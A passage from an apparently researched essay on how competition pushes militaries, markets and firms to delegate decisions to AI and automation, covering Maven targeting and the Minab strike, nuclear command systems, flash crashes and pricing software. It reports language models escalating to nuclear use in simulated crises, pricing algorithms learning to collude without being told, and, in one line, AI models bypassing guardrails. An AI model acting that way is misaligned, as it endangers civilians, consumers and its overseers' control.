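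Five months later, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets it as a turn towards caution, partly in response to AI models that had bypassed their guardrails. But the memorandum also directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, calls its standard demanding. A system must perform reliably, hold up in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable when it drifts. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's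 policy and doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum.

The two documents conflict because testing normally takes time. If a model must be in service 30 days after release, testers have little time to find faults that appear only in the field. The department has also been short of people to do this work. By February 2026, its office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to an audit by Congress's watchdog reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

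Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from these reviews human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for a crew to handle, provided the systems do not target people. Phalanx fits that exemption. The June memorandum ordered another revision within 90 days, by early September. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and Horowitz wrote that the content of the update was still unknown.

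Hegseth has proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a 30 November memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. A new combatant command needs an act of Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers to it if Congress does not act. Its approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. Unmanned systems may still have remote operators, so the mission does not settle how many decisions will pass to machines. However, flying thousands of drones by hand at once would take a very large staff.

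### Targets faster than people can check them

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. It used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. If an analyst needed two hours to check each target, checking 1,000 in a day would take about 83 analysts working around the clock. At five minutes per target, four analysts could do it. Planners can spread this work over the preceding months, but only if they know the targets in advance and the information stays current.

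Israel's army had a similar problem in Gaza. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that soldiers often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas members and was wrong as much as 10% of the time. A person approved each strike, but this review did little to correct the system's errors.

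On the first day of the war, the US military hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. A fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times (2026), and satellite images showed a sports field and brightly painted walls. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the school as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the number of dead at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead.

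Commanders at Central Command held formal authority over the strikes. AI's contribution is harder to establish, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation and most accounts rely on anonymous officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the administration, summarises the fullest of these accounts, a Bloomberg investigation. With Maven, staff vetted targets in minutes instead of hours, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence about the site, but it did not. An analyst had noticed the changes at the school in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

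Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, differs from Bloomberg's account, in which people trusted the machine too much. According to Cohen's sources, the databases did contain warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the databases flagged the files as old and Maven did not detect that this particular building had become a school. The remedies differ, though, because more alerts might help staff who rely on software to spot errors but would do little to restrain commanders who override alerts to save time.

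Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data. Retired general David Petraeus said he believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also relays Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site. Even if Petraeus is right, an officer who approves a recommendation within minutes, based on a file nobody has rechecked, has little real authority.

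The same kind of error can occur without AI. In 1999, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of bad target data, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin, according to TRT World. At Minab, Maven probably added speed. It let a small staff process a list that would otherwise have been too long, which removed a practical limit on how many outdated entries could become strikes in one day. Without Maven, commanders might have struck fewer targets, or the same number with even less checking.

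Staff cuts also mattered. Erfan reports that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such specialist reviewed the site. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to do so. The amount of checking that is feasible depends on the time available, and here the attacker chose the date and pace.

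After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct errors in the official databases. Central Command also tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. The advice after Patriot was to give crews more control, whereas much of the remedy after Minab was to have Maven check its own inputs. These checks may well catch errors, but they also give staff another reason to trust the result.

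Competitive pressure may explain only part of this pace. No account of Minab suggests that Iran had a faster targeting system that forced the Americans to hurry, and they had other reasons for speed, since targets move and surprise wears off. It is also unclear whether the speed brought a large advantage. The US military struck 13,000 targets within a month, and by July the head of Central Command reported that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. This war shows that a large increase in strikes can bring a much smaller gain in *g*, though one war cannot show that a slower campaign would have done better.

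The evidence that AI targeting reduces harm is also weak. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia protected civilians. Civilian deaths rose, though this doesn't prove that Maven was the cause, since other things about the campaign may also have changed. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries need to check the results of strikes to know whether their tools make things better or worse.

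Meanwhile the military has come to depend on Maven. The Pentagon gave it long-term status as a "program of record" in March (*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, 2026), and more than 100,000 personnel now use it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East based on an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. Officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation when military planes were already in the air. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays the story, which rests on four anonymous sources. Central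 Command did not immediately comment.

The chatbot had no formal authority. The analyst was responsible for the report and commanders were responsible for the operation, but both relied on the chatbot's claim. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford University researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

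It isn't known how officials found the error, but they had time to find it because planes and boarding parties take hours to get into position. If the false report had been about a missile launch, they would have had only minutes.

### Frightened people and calm machines

People under pressure also make terrible decisions. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Navy investigators attributed the misreading largely to stress. A machine relying only on the recorded altitude would have had less reason to fire.

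The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear or anger, and because it doesn't need to protect itself, it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. People can also write its rules calmly in advance and test them on thousands of cases.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. After 20 hours of fighting, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine gunners all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have prevented this. He still opposes letting AI make lethal decisions in ground combat, where a child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb.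 He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where situations are less ambiguous.

His distinction is more useful than a general comparison of people with machines, although the Patriot shootings took place in the air, where he expects autonomy to do better. A fault in shared software can also affect every battery that runs it, whereas an exhausted officer affects only one platoon. Such faults are tolerable if they are rare and each does limited damage, but not if a single one could start a nuclear war.

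### Why nuclear launch has been different

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system showed one and then several American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Soviet forces were on alert for retaliation after shooting down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, had to assess the alarm for his superiors. He judged it false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had registered as rocket exhaust on the satellites' sensors.

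Only the Soviet leadership could authorize a launch, but they would have had only minutes to decide, and Petrov's report could have determined what they believed. In the terms used for the bank, he had a share of real authority, and he used it to reject the machine's warning. The case is often cited as a reason to keep a human in the loop, which the United States and China endorsed in a joint statement in 2024. But it also shows that having a human present is not enough. That person must know the system well enough to doubt it and be willing to act on that doubt, as Petrov was. A less experienced officer might have passed the alarm on.

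The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command with a system called Perimeter, which David Hoffman describes in his history *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders could switch it on during a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and tested whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it, so the final decision to launch stayed with people.

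A system of this kind can relieve the pressure to launch early. Suppose a leader receives a warning that is true with probability *p*. If it is true and the leader waits, the country loses its ability to retaliate, a loss of 1. If it is false and the leader launches, the country starts a needless nuclear war, a loss of 4. These values are invented, and only their ratio matters. Launching has the lower expected loss when *p* > 4(1 − *p*), or above 80%. If Perimeter preserves nine-tenths of the ability to retaliate, the loss from waiting falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to about 98%. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, defended it on the grounds that a leader with an uncertain warning could turn it on and wait.

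The threshold falls again if leaders believe that an enemy could destroy the system or use AI to find their submarines. Perimeter could also make a crisis worse in ways that the calculation leaves out. If an enemy detected that leaders had switched it on, it might take this as preparation for war. Faulty sensors and a broken communications link could pass authority to the bunker after an accident. Because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, the system could not serve as a commitment in Schelling's sense and discourage a strike on Moscow, which was part of its purpose.

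### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested how language models behave when they play leaders in a crisis. In each simulation, one model ran all eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The simulations began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the countries could choose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm.

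In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London found that newer models used nuclear weapons much more often. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers against one another in 21 games, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%), but full-scale nuclear attack remained rare. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a deadline, but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

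These results are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. Both studies used text games with invented countries, and the models may treat such a game as fiction or as a contest to win. Stronger models than those Payne tested have since been released. No people played the same games, so the studies can't show whether the models were more reckless than people would have been.

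Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, though the scenario was a crisis between the United States and China that was not about nuclear launch. They gave it to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to language models simulating such teams. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the details of the scenario. In a smaller exercise about Taiwan, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI team proposed plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid that the human team had not considered while it concentrated on the decisions it saw as most urgent. An AI adviser could therefore give a leader more options, but a leader with ten minutes to decide may not have time to read them.

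## How trading moved from people to algorithms

Unlike a warship's commander, who can choose when to switch on the automatic mode, a firm that quotes prices on an electronic stock exchange has to let software set its prices all day, because its rivals can react to news within a few millionths of a second.

As late as the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades. Competition between exchanges helped end this. In early 1997, most trading in futures on German government bonds took place on the floor of LIFFE, a London exchange. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date.) DTB, a German exchange, offered nearly the same contract on screens at lower cost. Traders want to be where other traders are, so DTB gained market share slowly at first and then very fast. By late 1998, it had almost the whole market. LIFFE moved its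 contracts to screens within about two years.

Firms let the programs that replaced floor traders decide what to buy and sell, with no time for anyone to approve each order. Most of these programs follow fixed rules, and few people would call them AI, but trading still provides nearly forty years of evidence on what people do after this kind of delegation goes wrong.

### Why a few microseconds matter

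Suppose a firm offers 1,000 shares at £10.01 on one exchange, and a large buyer then pushes the price on another exchange up to £10.05. The firm's offer is now four pence too cheap, so its computer sends a message to cancel it. Rivals' computers detect the same price change and send messages to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a rival's message arrives first, even by five microseconds (millionths of a second), the rival gets the shares at £10.01 and can sell them at £10.05, gaining £40 at the firm's expense. Traders call this sniping, or picking off a stale quote.

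The rival can profit without secret information or a better forecast. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the profit to the exchange's rules, which put one firm's order first even when all firms see the news at the same instant and have the same equipment. If one firm is quoting and four equally fast firms are trying to snipe its outdated quote, the quoting firm cancels in time only one time in five. It loses £32 on average each time the price jumps, and recovers this by offering all its customers slightly worse prices. A firm slower than the rest loses the full £40 every time. It can buy faster equipment, quote much worse prices or stop quoting.

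Budish and his co-authors examined two investments that track the same index of 500 large American companies, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one jumps, a fast trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one before the other price catches up. In price records from 2005 to 2011, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 7. The median profit per opportunity barely changed, and the researchers estimated the total at about $75 million a year. Faster equipment therefore affected which firms made the profit but did not eliminate it. In 2010 a company opened a cable between the two cities that had cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time by three milliseconds. Microwave links were soon faster. As in the delegation game, each firm had to pay for speed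 because the others did.

That estimate covers one pair of investments. Measuring the whole race is harder because ordinary market data contain only the orders that succeed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used data that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority obtained, containing every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. The 2.2 billion messages covered 350 large companies and included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

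The average share among the 100 largest companies had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds, in which light travels at most three kilometres. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of random delays in the exchange's computers. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of the races.

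Investors pay for these races through worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the charge at about £53 on a £1 million trade outside the races, and calculate that a market without races would be 17% cheaper to trade in. Extending their figures to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, though nine weeks of London data are a thin basis for a global estimate. They also say that ordinary households need not worry about the cost when they plan their savings. But the few firms that win the races make a lot of money from them, which gives those firms a strong reason to defend the present rules.

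### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987, when people still ran the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6%. Many people blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a fund follows a computer model and sells shares as prices fall. In a simple version, the fund chooses a minimum value and holds shares worth five times the gap between its total value and that minimum. A fund with $100 million and a minimum of $90 million holds $50 million in shares. If share prices drop by 10%, its shares are worth $45 million and the whole fund is worth $95 million. The rule now allows only $25 million in shares, so the fund must sell $20 million's worth into a falling market.

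This protects one fund well enough, but if many funds follow the same rule, their sales lower prices further and trigger more sales. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash for the White House, found that three portfolio insurers had sold just under $2 billion of shares that day and three had sold futures equivalent to another $2.8 billion. In its view, portfolio insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity", since there were enough buyers for a few sellers but not for everyone at once. The CFTC (1988), the American futures regulator, doubted the theory of a downward spiral, arguing that the interaction between futures and shares was at most brief and limited, and resulted from a general fall in prices instead of causing it. Prices also fell heavily in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance, so the strategy probably made the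 crash worse but wasn't its main cause.

The next morning, the New York exchange came close to returning a decision from computers to people. It barred index arbitrageurs from its automatic order system. These computerised traders buy futures and sell shares when the futures are cheap compared with the shares. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2006) reports that portfolio insurers kept selling futures, but the arbitrageurs who would normally have bought them were missing, so the two markets became partly disconnected. The exchange later used a milder rule that restricted such trading only on days of large price moves, and scrapped it in 2007.

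Portfolio insurance lost favour, but the share of trading done by computers continued to grow. According to Rubinstein's *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988), most programmes still delivered the minimum return they had promised, but many did worse than expected because the strategy needs low trading costs and prices that move without jumps. Even so, the crash made investors more eager for protection, and some firms tried to repair the product, according to *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, an article published by an asset manager.

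### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program sold contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule works if high volume means there are many buyers. That afternoon, fast-trading firms were passing many of the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster, without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts.

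During the flash crash of May 2010, a trading program sold about 35,000 contracts within 13 minutes, by which time buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Dow fell by nearly 1,000 points and briefly lost $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

Twenty-eight seconds after 2.45, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still submit, change and cancel orders during the halt, but the exchange executed none of them. It then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each trading day. Prices steadied and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for most people to grasp what is happening, so the pause mainly helped other programs. Nobody had switched off the selling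 program, which ran until 2.51 as prices rose, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The timing suggests that the pause helped, although a single event can't prove it. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short if real news caused a fall. The pause also covered only one market. Over 20 minutes that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in some 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% away from their 2.40 prices. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, but the same kinds of program were trading again the next morning.

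Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the contract. The fastest traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three days before. They and other short-term traders together never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, a small fraction of what the program had to sell. The market's rules did not require them to buy more.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new software happened to switch it on. The old code had counted completed trades and stopped when a customer's order was filled. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the old code, so the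 server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American stock market regulator, describes how Knight's trading software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Knight lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because the emails were not designed as alerts. Senior staff soon saw enormous positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. Engineers then tried to restore the previous software by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to make the same error.

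Going back to the old version made things worse because the fault was in the old version. People at Knight were supervising the system and watched the positions grow, but they had no procedure for deciding what to do and could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The fine was the first under a rule that had already required brokers to have automatic checks on their orders (SEC, 2013). By the time of the settlement, Knight had merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm, and the combined company kept trading by algorithm.

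### Why the floor did not return

The 1987 crash is weak evidence that bringing back the trading floor would make markets calmer. On the New York exchange, each share had a specialist responsible for keeping its market orderly. On the day of the crash, 11 of the 30 companies in the Dow opened late, and the exchange reported some trades more than an hour after they happened. Carlson writes that many specialists bought shares to slow the fall, though others apparently did not, and those who did were running out of money.

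Electronic trading also made markets cheaper for investors. An exchange that returned to floor trading on its own would have offered slower service at worse prices and lost its customers, as LIFFE did. If every exchange had returned together, none would have lost customers to a faster rival, but investors would still have paid more. In the air defence game, both states gain from a joint return if the burden of switching back is small enough, but most investors would lose from a joint return to the floor, even though the speed race is wasteful.

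Trading now also involves more messages than a human staff could handle. In the London data, the exchange and its traders sent each other about 150,000 messages a day for each stock, or roughly five every second. Most trading floors have closed. By 2015 they handled about 1% of futures trading at the owner of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which closed most of its floors that July. The New York exchange shut its floor for two months in 2020 because of the pandemic, and trading continued electronically.

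### Stopping a failure and slowing the race

After each failure, regulators and exchanges added limits to automated trading. Most of these limits contain damage and leave the reward for speed untouched.

| Limit | What it does | Stops a failure? | Reduces the race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | Halts all share trading after a large fall | Pauses it | No |
| Price band | Blocks trades far from a share's recent price | Limits it | No |
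| Pre-trade check | Rejects orders that break a size, price or capital limit | Yes, if well set | No |
| Kill switch | Cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones | Yes, once someone or something triggers it | No |
| Speed bump | Delays some messages very slightly | No | In part |
| Batch auction | Collects orders and matches them at one price | Perhaps | Yes, in theory |

American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after the 1987 crash. Under the current rules, the New York exchange halts trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020. On three of those days, the market closed below the level at which trading had stopped. These further falls don't show that the halts failed, because a halt can only give people time to think.

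A halt can also make matters worse if traders see it coming and rush to sell first. During the 1987 crash, the SEC's chairman said he might discuss a very brief halt with the exchange, and rumours of a closure prompted more sales. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after 7%. The breaker closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the breaker that evening. Because the two thresholds were so close together, traders had good reason to sell as the market neared the first one.

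Price bands apply to individual shares. After the flash crash, American exchanges first paused trading in shares that moved too far, then adopted bands that for large companies usually allow trades within 5% of the average price over the last five minutes. The bands should prevent trades at absurd prices like those of 2010. But on 24 August 2015, a turbulent morning triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were paused, so the bands probably added to the confusion.

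Trading errors cost a firm the least when it catches them before sending the order. Knight lacked checks at that stage, and Citigroup's were only partial. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that a hard limit in Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through them, so the confirmation step did not ensure that anyone had read them.

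Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. If Knight's losses had grown evenly, a switch pressed after two minutes would have kept them to about $20 million. Knight would still have had to sell what it had already bought, and someone would have had to realize within two minutes that the machine was wrong, which is the difficulty Wiener raised in 1960. A switch that is safe for one firm to use may also be dangerous if many firms use theirs together. In their findings on the flash crash, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), regulators warned that a crisis can develop when many participants withdraw from a market at once.

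Competition on speed works against these safeguards, because a firm that spends ten microseconds on a check can lose a trade it would otherwise have won by five. Delaying all messages equally would not change the order in which they arrive, so exchanges that use delays, known as speed bumps, treat some messages differently. IEX, an American exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds and uses the time to update the prices of certain orders already on its books, so that snipers arrive too late to trade at the old prices. The evidence on such designs is limited and mixed. When the Canadian exchange Alpha began delaying most orders in 2015 but let some quoting firms skip the delay, a study by Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that those firms benefited while trading costs in the wider market rose.

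Budish and colleagues propose going further with batch auctions, in which exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them at a single price. In the £10.01 example, the firm's cancellation would almost always arrive before the auction, even if it were five microseconds behind the snipers. If it did not, the snipers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price to about £10.05 and leave the gain with the seller. Being five microseconds faster would help only if the news came in the last five microseconds of the interval, which would happen about once in 20,000 times.

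In a submission to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim added that firms would no longer have a reason to make their code less robust to gain speed, and that markets would probably have fewer small flash crashes. This is a plausible but untested prediction. The 17% saving was also calculated from continuous-market data, not measured in a trial of auctions. The Taiwan Stock Exchange moved the other way in March 2020, when it replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading. A market-wide rule would spare any single exchange the risk of going first. Even then, algorithms would decide what to bid, and nobody could supervise ten auctions a second by hand.

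### AI in banks and markets today

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, three-quarters of financial firms said they already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (Sisodia, 2026) cites these figures as a sign that finance is becoming more automated "without becoming fully unsupervised".

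The 2% is a share of uses, though, and the share of decisions may be very different. If a bank has 50 uses of AI, one autonomous system that screens every card payment for fraud may make more decisions than the other 49 together. A use also counts as supervised even if an officer approves everything the system recommends. The survey is two years old, from before most banks had AI agents that could carry out long tasks, but Sisodia's October 2026 review still uses it to measure the extent of autonomy.

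Firms automated trading early, although a bad trade can cost hundreds of millions within an hour. Sisodia recommends that firms delegate more only where people can check and reverse a decision, and argues that this explains why banks can automate document summaries sooner than lending or trading. That explanation may fit language models in banks, but it does not fit the history of trading. Where rivals compete on speed, they may first automate the decisions that are hardest to check.

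In lending, banks have used statistical scores for decades, and AI can now read documents that those scores ignored. In payments, much of the work on autonomy is still experimental. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements have tested whether an AI agent could manage a bank's cash during the day, deciding which payments to send immediately and which to hold back. In trading, Sisodia cites researchers at the Wharton business school who found that programs that learn by trial and error could come to collude without communicating or intending to. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that such programs might also learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

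Central banks worry most about many firms using similar models. Ten firms with separate models that each misjudge the market on one day in a hundred will almost never all be wrong on the same day, but firms that share a model may be, as the portfolio insurers were. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the main economies, listed this danger in November 2024, along with dependence on a few suppliers. When firms in the British survey named their model suppliers, three companies accounted for 44% of the answers.

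No known crisis has come from shared AI models, and firms using the same model may still act differently because they give it different instructions and hold different investments. But regulators may not see the danger building. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. An error in lending would be especially hard to notice. In the 2010 flash crash, traders could see from prices within minutes that something was wrong, and an exchange could stop trading for five seconds. Lending has no such circuit breaker, and if a shared model led many banks to refuse sound borrowers, the first signs might be businesses failing months later.

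## How competition moves business decisions to AI

Few companies outside finance compete in microseconds. A petrol station or a software firm could wait a few hours for a person to make a decision without losing much to a faster rival. Such companies still delegate decisions to AI because it costs less than staff or does more work, and because managers expect rivals to benefit from using it.

### Prices

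When companies let software set their prices, its speed can keep prices high, even though it also lets them undercut rivals within minutes. If a rival matches every price cut immediately, a cut wins few extra customers and lowers both firms' profits, so neither has much reason to make one.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn this by trial and error. In their simulated market, two firms each let an algorithm choose among 15 prices, round after round. The algorithm knows what both firms charged in the last round, which gives 225 possible situations. For each situation and each price, it stores an estimate of long-run profit. After every round it corrects the estimate it has just used:

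new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a random one, less often as the rounds go on. The researchers did not tell the algorithms to cooperate or give them a way to communicate. Even so, the two firms' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With three firms the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

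High prices alone could mean the algorithms had learned badly. To check this, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money more than 95% of the time. When the algorithms had no memory, and so could not punish a rival for cutting its price, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

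The main weakness of the result is that the algorithms learn slowly. Calvano and colleagues report that with typical settings the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or about 19 months at one price change a minute. But prices begin to rise much earlier, and a vendor could train its software in a simulation before selling it.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought it, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day and faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed abruptly within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met this test. To separate the software's effect from other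 reasons for rising margins, they predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software.

Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, summarise the results in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023). Adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15% on average. Stations without a local rival had no such gain. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than where none had. After all had adopted, a station was more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the simulations, although the researchers have no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any company. They also can't tell whether separate programs learned to coordinate or stations had bought the same one.

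Unlike the two states in the air defence game, the stations do not regret delegating. Suppose two stations each earn €100 a day with hand-set prices, about the same if only one adopts pricing software, and €140 each if both do. Neither gains by going first, but once both have adopted the software, neither wants to go back, alone or together. They would keep it even if going back cost nothing. The external cost falls on drivers, who have no say in the decision. Clark and Ershov report that, according to vendors, a large majority of customers let the software run without human intervention.

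### RealPage and American rents

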